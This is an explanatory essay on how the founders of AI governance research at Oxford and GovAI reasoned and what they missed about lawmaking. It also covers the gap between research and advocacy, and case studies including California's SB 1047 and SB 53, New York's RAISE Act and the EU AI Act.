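# What the founders of AI governance research did not know about law, politics and foreign states

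## Who founded AI governance research, and what they were trained in

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the research on them. The research field took shape in the 2010s, when a small group of researchers, funders and institutes began to ask how states and companies should handle AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. The group centred on the University of Oxford and the networks of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. The early AI governance community consists of the people and organisations that worked on governing advanced AI before about 2020. Many of them shared the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, which is known as longtermism.

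Lawyers, political scientists and specialists on particular countries later objected that the community's proposals misjudged how legislatures pass laws, what regulators are allowed to do, how treaties form and how foreign governments decide. A disciplinary gap here means a mistake or omission in a proposal that a trained specialist in the relevant field would probably have caught. The usual explanation, that the founders were philosophers and economists writing about subjects they had never studied, is roughly right for the first ten years but much less so afterwards.

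### How a book chapter became a field

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its long-serving researchers, reports that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director and shared offices with a centre for practical ethics. It was funded partly by a European Union grant to study the ethics of human enhancement, and AI was one of several concerns.

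AI became the main subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) more or less by accident. In 2009 its director, Nick Bostrom, began a book on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. People at a conference in Oxford in January 2011 received an early manuscript. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, the problem of building systems that do what people intend. *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that grew out of the AI chapter, dealt with machines vastly better than humans at all important tasks, and it sold widely. Conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017 brought leading AI researchers into the discussion.

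Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who would lead the work, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world…*, that AI governance research lagged about two years behind safety research, probably because AI researchers saw the problem first and social scientists were further from it. He had long reassured friends that there was still time, since machines still played the board game Go worse than people did. In 2016 DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players, and Dafoe got in touch with Bostrom. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) dates its work from that year in its *Annual Report 2024*. By May 2018 it had almost a dozen people inside FHI. Dafoe drafted a research programme in July 2017 and published it in August 2018.

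FHI closed in April 2024. The Decoder's article *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate, but his institute couldn't survive academia* drew on Sandberg's account and attributed the closure to bureaucratic hurdles. GovAI continued, and says its researchers' work contributed that year to the first authoritative international report on AI risks and to the European code of practice for general-purpose AI.

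### What they had studied

Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree at Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, a master's at Stockholm in philosophy and physics, further study at King's College London with a thesis in computational neuroscience, and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics. He then lectured for two years at Yale, in the philosophy department and an institute for social and policy studies. He has no degree in law, politics or economics.

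Dafoe, by contrast, began a doctorate at Cornell in science and technology studies (STS), the social-scientific study of how scientific knowledge and technology are made and gain authority. He had hoped the label was vague enough to let him study AI and humanity, but found that at Cornell it meant social constructivism, which explains technologies by the choices and beliefs of social groups. In his master's thesis, he argued instead that military and economic competition limits how far a people can construct the society it wants. One of his cases was Japan under the Tokugawa rulers, who tried to isolate the country until the American navy arrived. He left STS over this disagreement about theory, moved to political science and wrote his doctorate on war and peace among great powers. He became the first organiser of AI governance research, which STS scholars later criticised.

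By January 2018, Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale, according to a notice for one of his talks from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (*Governing the AI Revolution*, 2018). Lawfare's later author biography, *Allan Dafoe*, lists him as an associate professor at Oxford, with earlier research on the liberal peace, reputation and honour as motives for war, and statistical methods for causal inference.

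The early roles and writings of nine other people appear in Sandberg's history, Bostrom's list of publications, the references of Dafoe's published research programme *AI Governance* (2018), and Perry and Uuk's *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019).

| Person | Early role or work | Field of that work |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Founding director of FHI, 2005 | Philosophy |
| Toby Ord | Paper with Bostrom on status quo bias in bioethics, 2006 | Ethics |
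| Carl Shulman | Paper on states seeking advanced AI for military strength, 2009 | International strategy |
| Stuart Armstrong | Researcher at FHI, 2011 | Technical AI safety |
| Daniel Dewey | Researcher at FHI, 2012 | Technical AI safety |
| Allan Dafoe | Began collaborating with FHI, 2016; directed its governance centre | Political science |
| Miles Brundage | Classification of existing policies that bear on AI, 2016 | Public policy |
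| Carrick Flynn | Essay defining work on AI strategy and policy, 2017 | Policy and strategy |
| Katja Grace | Lead author of a survey of AI researchers' forecasts, 2017 | Forecasting |
| Ben Garfinkel | FHI report on cryptography and its effects on political institutions, 2018 | Cryptography and security |
| Remco Zwetsloot | FHI syllabus on AI and international security, 2018 | International security |

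Two of the eleven worked in philosophy and ethics, two in technical safety and one in forecasting. The other six worked on policy, security or relations between states, and all but one of them did that work in 2016 or later. The exception is Shulman, whose paper dates from 2009. A person's field of work is a less exact guide to their training than a degree, since a philosopher can write about arms control and a person with a law degree can write about strategy.

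It also agrees with Sandberg's description of the institute as a whole. He gives philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics as examples of the disciplines FHI drew on, and mentions neither law nor political science. Economics was represented through a sister programme at Oxford, where Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the much-cited estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. "Philosophy- and economics-trained" is therefore a fair label for Oxford before 2016, though an incomplete one, because mathematicians and computer scientists were at least as prominent as economists. The label doesn't fit the governance group that followed, since the thirty-nine people Dafoe thanks for help with his programme include the international relations scholars Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager and a former US Secretary of the Navy, Richard Danzig, as well as Bostrom,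 Ord, Shulman and several AI researchers.

The newcomers, though, joined an institution with established ways of thinking and an audience that shared them. Dafoe addressed his programme to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who gave priority to extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". The Effective Altruism label fits those ways of thinking and the funders better than it fits the staff.

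### How they reasoned

The founders' most basic habit was to rank problems by expected value, which is the size of a possible outcome multiplied by its probability. *Professor Nick Bostrom*, his official University of Oxford biography, lists "implications of consequentialism for global strategy" among his five main areas of work. Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that FHI would choose the questions where new insight would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. Under Dafoe's programme, researchers should prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, a standard test in effective altruism, and should weigh their own comparative advantage.

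In 2017, Dafoe calculated how many lives a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would save. He assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which gives roughly 10,000 trillion future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in ten trillion would then save a thousand lives in expectation. He warned against taking the numbers too seriously, but used them to show why someone who values the future at all will attend to small chances of extinction.

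This reasoning is flawed whether or not one accepts longtermism. The value of a proposal is V × Δp × q, where V is the value of the future, Δp is how far the proposal would lower the chance of catastrophe if governments carried it out as designed, and q is the chance that they do. V is astronomically large, but it is the same for every proposal, so the ranking depends only on Δp × q. A plan that is half as good on paper but five times as likely to get through a legislature intact has two and a half times the expected value. Expected-value reasoning therefore requires an estimate of q, and making that estimate requires studying politics.

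Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk made essentially this complaint in 2019, without the algebra. Perry was an independent researcher in Berkeley and Uuk worked at Effective Altruism Estonia, so neither was a hostile outsider. They found that the literature had studied which problems existed and what should be done about them, but had said little about how governments make policy. Their example was an earlier proposal for a limited AI system that would watch the world and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They asked whether a government could adopt such a policy at all, and whether the policy would still do the same thing after passing through the legislature and the executive, or the system's mission would creep over time. They conceded that Dafoe's programme touched on several aspects of policymaking, including public opinion and the drift of institutions from their purpose, but they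 found no account of implementation in it.

A second habit was to treat states and companies as players who pursue their interests as well as their information allows. The early models of AI races come from it, and so do the six conditions under which Dafoe expected states to cooperate over transformative AI. Cooperation is likelier, he conjectured, when:

- the parties see a strong interest in agreement;
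- they otherwise trust each other;
- they agree on what compliance would consist of;
- anyone can check compliance easily, publicly and fast;
- a party loses little if the other side cheats;
- the incentives to cheat are otherwise low.

He judged AI worse placed than other domains on the last four. He thought it might do better on interest if governments came to see an unrestrained race as a threat to their existence. It might also do better on trust, because he considered relations between China and the West at the time relatively cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

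A large part of political science also reasons this way, and it did not learn to do so from philosophers. Dafoe himself points to public choice and social choice theory, the discipline's more mathematical branches. Scholars of bureaucratic politics, another part of the discipline, disagree with this approach. They explain government decisions by bargaining among agencies and officials with different interests, and they distrust any model of the state as a unitary actor, one decision-maker with one set of goals. A field led by a political scientist could therefore use either kind of political science.

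The remaining habit was to design the ideal institution before asking how anyone could bring it about, and the 2018 programme is structured this way.

### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as finding global rules and institutions under which people will develop and use advanced AI for the general benefit. He divides the work into three clusters and compares them to parts of building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like the contest among developers, residents and businesses, and the harm they may do one another. Ideal governance is like a master plan they might all agree on.

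Research on the technical landscape covers what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how hard they will be to make safe. It also raises political questions, because the amount of government needed depends on how much performance is lost in making systems safe. Dafoe argues that the world can manage without radical institutional change if safe systems perform nearly as well as unsafe ones. If making systems safe greatly reduces their performance, and small leads over rivals bring large rewards, the solutions may have to be more extreme. He also asks whether outsiders could observe that a system is safe, since any inspection agreement would depend on it, and he mentions legal protection for whistleblowers and including AI scientists in decision-making.

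The cluster on politics covers law and government at the greatest length. Under domestic politics, Dafoe asks whether surveillance and autonomous weapons will strengthen authoritarian rule, how inequality will affect democracy, and how public opinion might produce rushed regulation. His example is the Soviet satellite Sputnik. American intelligence knew of Soviet progress beforehand and the Eisenhower administration tried to play down the launch, but public alarm redirected US technology policy within months. Under political economy, he covers monopoly, the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google, patents and trade secrets, and whether states could agree on a global tax system before AI companies moved their capital to wherever taxes were lowest. Under security, he asks what legal tools a state could use to close off AI research and control the companies that do it.

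He ranks international commitments by strength, from informal norms through soft law (agreements that guide conduct but are not legally binding) to treaties and then standing institutions. He thinks customary international law is unlikely to matter between the great powers without a judiciary they recognise. He also sketches four models for an international agency. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A third would have the means to enforce cooperation itself. The strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. He immediately asks why great powers would give up so much, and refers readers to the failure of that plan and the success of later arms control.

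In the cluster on ideal governance, Dafoe asks what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. The cluster covers shared values, how to design institutions that neither a tyrant nor a majority could capture, and how to write an attractive common vision. He lists safeguards countries have used, such as free elections, independent courts and federalism. He suggests that a sufficiently appealing and self-enforcing model might itself draw rivals out of their race, and that "the problem then reduces to one of sequencing", of getting from the present situation to that model. Sequencing is most of the job for a specialist in legislation or treaties. Dafoe acknowledged that this cluster was the least developed of the three, both in writing and among the people working in the field.

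The programme contains dozens of legal and political questions, many of them good ones, so it is false that the founders never thought about law and politics. But no question in the chapter on domestic politics concerns getting a bill through a committee, delegated authority (the power to make binding rules that a legislature gives an agency by statute), or what happens when two agencies want the same job. When Dafoe lists the expertise each part of the work needs, he names economic modellers, statisticians, historians of technology, specialists in international relations and national security, political theorists, psychologists and even scholars of religion, but no legal scholars.

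### What the founders asked for

The founders did ask for help early. In the abstract of his CISAC talk in January 2018, Dafoe wrote that work on the problem "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise". That May he told Wiblin and Harris that "we basically need a social science of the AI revolution". His published research programme opens with a warning that it covers topics beyond his expertise and an invitation to experts to write short reviews of whatever it neglects. He also urged the field to learn about institutional design from political scientists, and to recruit them, "rather than trying to reinvent good governance".

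Recruitment was difficult both because of how political science worked and because the new field was poorly defined. Dafoe said in the same interview that nearly every political scientist he had spoken to thought the subject important, but that parts of the discipline prize experiments and quantitative data, neither of which is available for the future. Few professors worked on transformative AI, so students had to present it as a case of an accepted topic, such as the control of technologies with both civilian and military uses. Within the field, Flynn had described the most urgent task as "disentangling", turning vague possibilities into questions someone could research. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that such a new field needed unusually bold, creative and intelligent people. Dafoe agreed, but added that diplomatic historians, scholars of institutions and others already had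 well-defined questions to work on. Hiring for general brilliance can leave a field short of people who know how a particular committee or ministry works, and this seems a likelier cause of disciplinary gaps than contempt for other disciplines.

In 2020 Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written results, in the expertise, credibility, networks and access that researchers build up while producing them. He thought any blueprint for international control drafted many years ahead was almost certain to fail. The atomic precedent had depended on bargaining between Washington and Moscow, technical details, and the temperaments of a few officials, none of which a planner could have known in advance. He wanted the field to be a hub connected to computer science, social science and policymaking.

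If he was right, a flaw in an old proposal proves less than it seems to, because the proposal was partly an exercise. But this defence works only if the exercise trained or attracted people who could spot such a flaw in a real bill or treaty, and that depends on whether lawyers, political scientists and area specialists joined the field. A legislator who picked up one of these proposals also could not be expected to know it was an exercise.

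Any claim of a disciplinary gap therefore has to show three things. The first is what the proposal assumed, based on its own text, since the founders raised more legal and political questions than their reputation suggests. The second is that specialists at the time knew something that contradicted the assumption, or the complaint is only hindsight. The third is what happened when a legislature voted, an agency acted or a government negotiated, because specialists can be wrong too, and a gap matters little if it didn't affect the outcome.

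## Passing a law: what the early proposals left out

When a proposal needs a statute, the chance that a government carries it out as designed, the q in V × Δp × q, is the product of the chances of clearing several steps. Someone has to draft a bill, a member has to introduce it, a committee has to approve it, its main provisions have to survive amendment, both chambers have to pass it, and a president or governor has to sign it. A bill with a 70% chance at each of these six steps has a 12% chance overall. Most bills have a much lower chance. Members of Congress introduce well over ten thousand bills in a typical two-year term, and a few hundred become law.

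Perry and Uuk complained in 2019 that the early AI governance community had said little about any of this. The fullest later complaint comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws from 2023 to 2025. His CAIP biography, *Jason Green-Lowe*, lists a Harvard law degree and more than a decade as a product safety litigator and adviser to nonprofits. In a 2025 series of essays, he argued that the field employed too many researchers and too few people to take their ideas to legislators.

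### From an idea to a statute

Drafting turns an aim into legal text that names an agency, gives it powers and deadlines, and sets penalties. Outsiders have to make these choices, but they don't need to produce perfect text, because lawyers in Congress's Office of Legislative Counsel put members' bills into proper form. When CAIP drafted a bill for a federal office to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, staffers kept asking which department would run it. CAIP talked to people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and learned that NIST does not regulate and did not want to start. A literature review would not have revealed that preference. CAIP chose a new office in the Commerce Department, as Senator Mitt Romney did in a bill of December 2024. At this step, the early community could offer models of international agencies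 and long lists of questions, but very little statutory text.

A bill then needs a sponsor, a member willing to use political capital on it, and advocates reach sponsors through their staff. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. In December 2024 he met at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI developers. A network of scholars in Oxford gives little access to a legislative director in Washington, though Dafoe had counted networks and access among the main products of governance research. CAIP held 406 congressional meetings in its first two years, and Green-Lowe reports that many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks.

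Most bills die in committee, because the chair decides which ones get a hearing and a vote. Support from organised groups matters because congressional offices prefer to back bills that can pass, and one of the most common questions in CAIP's meetings was what some other group thought of its policy. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, to stop terrorists from ordering dangerous sequences designed with AI. The bill was fairly uncontroversial, but CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. The early community had written a good deal about how engineered pandemics could cause extinction, and the field's organisations could easily have added their names.

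Amending a bill requires someone present who knows which provisions it can lose and still work. CAIP persuaded three offices to change their draft bills. The changes strengthened a safety office, protected the financial independence of its officials, or moved new powers to an agency able to use them. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. A lawyer or a former committee aide has the skills to make such changes, but the founders did not ask for either in their programme.

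A bill needs a majority on the House floor and, in most cases, the votes of sixty of the hundred senators to end debate. Few AI bills could get those votes on their own, so experienced advocates follow the common Washington practice of trying to attach their provisions to bills that Congress has to pass every year, chiefly the defence authorisation and the spending bills. By 2025 CAIP had submitted fifteen such proposals, several at the invitation of congressional offices.

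The last step in passing a law is the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A president can also bypass Congress with an executive order, as President Biden did in October 2023. His order, the AI safety movement's largest early success in Washington, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

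Readers of Green-Lowe's essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) argued over whether the executive order had been a mistake. One commenter said that advocates had taken technocratic ideas to the people then in power, and that the administration's adoption of these previously neutral ideas was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe agreed that it was careless to back a measure that only one party supported, and added that a company could have complied with the order by reporting a dangerous model and still released it. The commenter replied that Congress had seemed unlikely to act soon, and that a duty to report bad results gives a company a reason to avoid them. Neither disputed that an executive order is easier to obtain and to revoke than a statute. In Green-Lowe's experience, Republican staffers were still open to the subject in 2025 and were waiting for the new administration's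 position.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe counted the people working on US AI governance from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, classed staff in government relations, communications and outreach as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats this ratio as a sign that the field gives more status to research than to advocacy.

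He sorted people into researchers and advocates himself and kept the list private, though he offered to show it to people with a specific objection. Outsiders can therefore check his arithmetic but not his classification. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also left out British research groups. By his figures, three of them employed 64 researchers, and adding those raises the ratio to 4.8. Many researchers also brief officials. If 200 of them spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, the ratio becomes 180 to 65, or 2.8. Under all of these assumptions, researchers outnumber advocates by well over two to one.

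Green-Lowe ranks work by its distance from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing and enforcing laws is zero steps away, lobbying is one, drafting is two, commenting on a proposal is three, and general theory is four or more. He argues that the further away the work is, the larger the team it must support to be worth doing, just as a surveyor is needed on a building site with a thousand carpenters but not on one with two.

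The analogy can be written as a formula. Suppose A advocates each achieve an amount f(R), which rises with the number of researchers R, so that the total is A × f(R). One more advocate adds f(R), and one more researcher adds A × f′(R), where f′(R) is the gain to each advocate from one more researcher. The researcher is the better hire only if f′(R)/f(R) is greater than 1/A. With about 56 advocates, an extra researcher has to make every one of them at least 1.8% more effective. Someone who writes the two-hundredth general overview of AI risk almost certainly won't do that, but someone who finds a flaw that would lead a court to strike down a bill might achieve several times that gain. So the formula supports Green-Lowe's complaint about the kind of research being done more strongly than his complaint about its quantity. It also assumes that research matters only through American lobbyists,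 though companies, standards bodies and European officials read it too.

Green-Lowe writes that the field was right to concentrate on research a decade earlier, because a new field needs to develop its concepts first. Some of the delay was also deliberate. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, saw no consensus even on whether it was good or bad to hasten AI development, and he tentatively endorsed a set of policies only in 2023. A funder who isn't sure which law would help has a sensible reason not to lobby for one, since Congress rarely repeals its statutes. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* rejects this reasoning for 2025, arguing that making developers check with an auditor, insurer or regulator before release is clearly better than leaving the decision to a chief executive who keeps most of the gains and bears few of the losses.

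### Eleven policies that nobody carried to a legislature

To show the harm the imbalance does, Green-Lowe listed eleven ideas that researchers had proposed, some of them years earlier. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for a decision-maker to adopt.

| Policy | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing windfall profits from advanced AI | GovAI proposal of 2020 with profit brackets | Wording for a company's charter or bylaws |
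| Antitrust waiver for safety talks between companies | Legal proposal of 2021 | A letter for the Justice Department to sign |
| Strict liability for harm caused by AI | Legal analyses from 2019 on | Statutory language for each state |
| Easier visas for AI researchers | The general idea | Visa types, legal authority, responsible office |
| Compulsory insurance | A paper on its benefits | Minimum cover, deductibles, exclusions |
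| Federal grants for safety research | A $20 million allocation in 2023 | A proposal for later years |
| International hotline for AI crises | A proposal of 2024 | Staffing, authority, text of an agreement |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | A technical paper of 2023 on inspections | Inspectors, penalties, cost estimates |
| Limits on lethal autonomous weapons | Calls for a ban from at least 30 countries | Treaty text and a defensible technical limit |
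| Industry standards | NIST's voluntary framework | Scorecards and signed company commitments |
| Access to models for outside researchers | Some companies' own programmes | Minimum terms and a public pledge |

Only about half of these need a legislature. A company can amend its own charter, and one official can sign an antitrust letter. Perhaps eight or nine of the eleven were never drafted, so the neglect was less complete than the list suggests. CAIP's model bill, the Responsible AI Act, contained sections on liability and on monitoring hardware, and Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to make exported chips report their location. Still, a drafter would have noticed missing details like those in the right-hand column. For example, a requirement to insure means little until somebody sets the minimum cover, and CAIP never settled on a figure.

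One commenter thought the backlog was healthy. He argued that a field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because ideas vary enormously in value and some that look good turn out to do harm. He stressed that he was no policy professional, but of the eleven proposals, only the antitrust waiver, the hotline and the monitoring of computing clusters seemed to him robustly good and useful soon. He thought compulsory insurance might encourage recklessness and easier visas might help spies. Green-Lowe accepted that the field could reasonably propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts, but he objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on proposing them when nobody had the job of comparing the ideas and choosing one to promote. When the commenter asked whether any organisation specialised in turning general proposals into bills, Green-Lowe said he knew of none.

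### A census of the funders

Green-Lowe attributes this to the people who give out the money being researchers themselves. He read the public biographies of staff who worked on AI grants at five funders (the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund). He counted someone as a political expert only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, excluding think tanks, with at least one job persuading others to adopt a position.

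He found one clear expert. Five more were close calls, with roughly two to four years of advocacy or an ambiguous record, and he counted each as half an expert. Ten had incidental experience such as internships, totaling about a year each. He counted each of them as 15% of an expert, reasoning that someone in mid-career has spent about seven times as long in the work. That makes 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 experts. To count researchers, he started with fifteen people whose background was mainly in research, then added half for each close call and half for each of three people from the incidental group who had also done substantial research. That makes 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every expert.

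The result depends heavily on the five close calls, some of which were vacancies that Longview had not yet filled. If all five are political experts, the ratio of researchers to political experts falls to 2.2 (16.5 to 7.5). If all five are researchers, it rises to 8.6 (21.5 to 2.5). Giving no credit for internships makes it 5.4, and counting only the clear cases makes it 15 to 1. He also classed some recent graduates as researchers. The ratio is too uncertain to quote to a decimal place, but researchers outnumber political experts in every version.

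Green-Lowe was not a neutral judge. He classified the biographies himself, and Open Philanthropy had already decided not to fund CAIP. He opened the series with an appeal for money, warning that CAIP would otherwise close within thirty days, and it did close. CAIP also had internal problems. It began with four volunteers, "none of whom had any prior political experience at all", and most of them left soon after it hired professionals. People familiar with the funders blamed its failure mainly on such problems, saying it hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. One of the five funders in the census, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had backed CAIP.

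The census can't show that the funders' backgrounds caused their choices, because an organisation that had already decided to fund research would hire people who can judge it, which would produce the same ratio. American tax law is another reason to fund research rather than advocacy. Gifts to a group that mainly lobbies (a 501(c)(4)) are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot make them at all. Advocacy can also do damage that a weak paper can't, by tying a subject to one political party or putting a bad rule into law.

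Green-Lowe sent all five funders a draft a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but he says none explained how it judged political projects without political staff. One grant manager said that public complaints of this kind would make such staff harder to recruit. Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025 and Longview advertised for one that June, which suggests that both had noticed the gap.

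Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, gives a funder's view of the same problem in *lukeprog's quick takes*, though he was not answering Green-Lowe. He credits most concrete progress, including the network of government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the draft European code of practice, to dozens of people who worked for years mostly out of sight. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is a small part of the job. His team at Open Philanthropy had looked for years for policy groups on the political right and found few worth funding, although millions of dollars were available. He confirmed that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, did not consider itself the right funder for some of that work. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy seldom met the people who could do it. Whichever of them was right about the cause, the shortage of fundable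 groups on the right was a serious weakness for a movement that needed Republican co-sponsors.

### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and later versions also required a training cost above $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and it would have let the state attorney general sue violators. Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, both part of the AI safety movement, co-sponsored it, so by 2024 people from the movement had supplied a draft, a sponsor and a coalition.

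The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Opposition then grew among large technology companies, investors and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August Wiener accepted amendments that dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9.

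Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a small model used in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous, and he asked for rules based on evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* discusses his veto alongside the view of the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is meaningless because no past data exist. The coalition behind the bill had won every vote in the legislature, but an override required 27 votes in the Senate, which the bill had, and 54 in the Assembly, where it was six short. California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

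Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on what should replace it. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured public disclosure, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around those ideas. The legislature passed it in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

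SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's earlier objection to regulating models by size, but put its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The bill dropped the earlier compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed it before the final votes, and industry opposition was milder than in 2024. The Secure AI Project, a group that works on state legislation, joined Encode as a co-sponsor.

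The veto delayed the bill by a year and stripped it of most of its force. In 2024, Wiener and the bill's sponsors had no reason to offer Newsom for taking their side against his state's largest industry, and the expert group later gave him one. A lack of political expertise does not fully explain the veto, because Wiener was an experienced legislator, the sponsors employed professional lobbyists, and a political scientist could not have promised them Newsom's signature.

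### Where the movement did well

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes worked closely with the Secure AI Project on the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, only after the legislature agreed to replace the ban with disclosure and incident reporting requirements close to those in California's law. She was the second governor to use the threat of a veto to get such a change. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, published by Mondaq in April 2026.

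The European Union went further. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on a text. The Commission's proposal for an AI Act in April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Advocates including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, pressed for such rules. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made their case much easier to explain, and the Parliament adopted obligations for these models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the obligations with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own AI companies. In December negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk, a category presumed to include any model trained with more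 than 10^25 operations. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the Commission in 2023 as civil society did, so the rules survived against a much larger lobby. It is hard to say how much credit the advocates deserve, since many members of the Parliament wanted to regulate ChatGPT regardless of what anyone in Oxford or Brussels told them. But the advocates had joined the debate more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and they had a specific change to ask for by the time the public became interested.

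The movement's main investment in Washington was in people. The Horizon fellowship places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies, and lukeprog notes that its fellows, whom Good Ventures helps to fund, regularly work with Republicans. This gives the movement the contact with staff that the early community lacked, but it also has a political drawback. When CAIP started in 2023, Green-Lowe recalls, the press tended to portray AI safety groups as naive or corrupt projects of billionaires with their own interests. He believes steady work with journalists later softened the coverage. He also doubts that fellows can replace experienced staff. A first-time fellow may have seen Congress only under divided government, and may misjudge what it will do when one party controls both chambers.

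### Congress and the states

Green-Lowe chose to work on Congress because only Congress could reliably overrule companies worth billions, and because a later president can cancel an executive order and Congress can override a state law. But Congress has produced mostly outlines on frontier AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023, but no bill. Romney and three colleagues turned a two-page framework into a bill in December 2024, but it dealt only with weapons of mass destruction. CAIP's model bill was much stronger. It required private audits and let a government office block a release, which amounts to a licensing regime, where a developer needs a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. As of October 2026, Congress had passed no such law.

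Congress came closer to stopping the states in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, after state officials of both parties, child-safety groups and musicians' representatives objected. AI safety groups also opposed the ban, but extinction risk motivated few senators' votes. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws in California and New York stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

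## Regulators: legal authority and rivalry inside government

When Congress does pass a law, the agency that carries it out needs legal authority from Congress, in words a court will accept. It also needs enough money, staff and political backing that bigger departments can't ignore it or take over its work. Proposals for governing AI often assumed that the regulator would have both the authority and the backing. Licensing proposals are the clearest example, because licensing requires more of a regulator than any other common proposal.

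### A licence to build or release a model

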